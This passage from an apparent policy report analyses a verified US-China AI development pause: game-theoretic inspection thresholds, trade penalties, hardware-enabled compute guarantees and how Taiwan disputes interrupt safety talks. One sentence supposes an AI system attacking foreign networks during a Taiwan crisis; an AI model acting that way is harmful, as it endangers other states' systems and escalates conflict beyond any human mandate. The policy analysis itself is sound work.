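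| Trade the cheater loses if caught | Detection needed if an undetected breach is worth 3.2 | Detection needed if it is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 63% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% |

A trade penalty of 0.6 would make less inspection necessary, and that lighter burden would keep the original pause going until about month 27 instead of month 19. Trade that the two countries open only to each other as signatories would do more. If it is worth 0.6 to each, it raises the value of complying as well as the penalty for getting caught, and both would accept more inspection. The pause would then last until about month 32, when Gan's game stops applying. But the trade has to be new, because if Washington threatened to end existing trade unless China signed, China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

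Trade penalties do almost nothing to deter a state that expects to escape detection. If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the penalty would have to be worth 4.8 to deter even the smaller breach, nearly twice the whole value of the pause. At 1 percent it would have to be worth about 68, and at zero no penalty would work because it would never be imposed.

The threat of losing trade may not deter a breach that gives a country a decisive lead. Everyone may learn of the breach once it has succeeded, and in principle the other country could end trade then. A loss of 0.7 would cancel the gain from the smaller breach even without inspections. But a country with a decisive lead may be able to replace the lost imports or force the other country to keep supplying them. This is the exception noted earlier to the general rule that future losses deter cheating. Countries can use trade to punish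 a breach that leaves their relationship intact, but they need to find a decisive breach early enough to stop it.

A threat to cut trade permanently would also be hard to believe. In October 2025 each government threatened a severe cut, then suspended its threat within weeks.

### Making inspection cheaper

In Gan's model, halving the cost of inspection extends the pause to about month 32, which is as late as the new trade would extend it and later than the trade penalty would. Cheaper inspection also helps against secret breaches, where trade is least effective. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research during the pause extends it from month 19 to about month 25, because complying becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

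Better hardware could make compliance easier to check. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues propose placing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitors its work. The second processor could produce records for inspectors or block work that broke rules the governments had agreed on. A companion report on international security treats these as separate models: hardware that helps states verify compliance, and hardware that enforces the rules itself.

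Such hardware might also make chips a less awkward reward. The United States could sell China chips that run medical software but cannot be used for a very large training run. The restriction would be imperfect, since running many copies of an existing model can also speed up AI research.

The larger difficulty is trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. A government that suspects hidden controls in ordinary chips is unlikely to welcome chips with controls openly built in, unless its own engineers can examine the design and the United States accepts the same devices. Inspectors would also still have to search for undeclared data centres, because millions of existing chips lack the second processor and China is building its own supply.

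Gan counts only the money and effort that inspection takes, but inspection may also reveal military secrets or commercial methods. Gan cites earlier research that treats this danger as a reason arms control is rare. Unlike a trade penalty, hardware that proved a training run was small without disclosing its contents would reduce the danger.

### How other disputes interrupt safety talks

China has repeatedly made safety talks depend on other disputes, above all Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended talks on climate change. The climate talks resumed after the US and Chinese presidents met that November. High-level military contacts resumed only after another summit a year later.

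In July 2024 China suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation, which had begun only eight months earlier, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Unlike military contacts and arms control, climate change has no connection with Taiwan. China had its own reasons to want the climate talks, so suspending them fits the definition of hostage-taking fairly well. It may have valued the military talks less than the United States did, in which case cancelling them let it protest without giving up much.

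An AI incident channel would be vulnerable to the same treatment, and governments would need it most when relations were at their worst. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If an AI system attacked foreign networks during a crisis over Taiwan, an unanswered call could leave each government unsure whether the other had ordered the attack. Taiwan came up again in Shenzhen, where Xi urged the United States to avoid major disruptions to the relationship.

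Xi and Biden made their statement on nuclear weapons even though arms-control talks were still suspended. The statement required no inspections or regular meetings, so there was less for either side to interrupt. A verified AI pause would be easier to interrupt because it would need inspectors at work every month.

### Linked or separate?

Keeping an AI agreement separate from trade protects it from trade disputes. The trade truce expires in January 2027, and The Diplomat observed in 2025 that several informal deals between the two countries had already collapsed that year. If the truce has a 30 percent chance of collapsing in a given year, an incident channel that depends on it has at most a 70 percent chance of surviving that year. Each renewal would also let either side threaten to close the channel to win trade concessions. Both countries benefit from quick warnings, so neither needs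 concessions on coal or tariffs to keep the channel open.

The case for linkage is stronger when a commitment requires a country to give up a lot. China has little reason to accept foreign inspectors and remain behind the United States unless it gets something in return, and lower risk may not be enough. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thought the governments might start with farm trade because early results there could build trust for harder subjects. His reasoning supports making progress on trade first, but neither side would have to make its AI promises conditional on soybean sales.

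A narrower link would suit a pause better. The United States could license Chinese companies to rent a limited amount of foreign computing power after each successful inspection, and withdraw the licences after a confirmed breach. The November rule gives it the legal means to do so. Rented chips would be easier to monitor and withdraw than exported ones, as is also true for smaller states. China could renew rare-earth licences on the same schedule, and withhold them if Washington withheld access to computing power without evidence of a breach.

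Taiwan would still be the weak point of this arrangement. The two governments could agree to continue inspections and the incident channel during any dispute outside the AI agreement, and to stop the licences only for a breach of the agreement. But China has accepted no such limit in its other safety talks, and a promise not to suspend contacts is easy to break. If inspections were regular, the United States could at least learn something from a suspension. If China shut out the inspectors during a dispute over Taiwan, the United States would have to decide whether China was protesting or starting a secret advance. In Gan's example, two years into a pause, it would have less than six months to find out.
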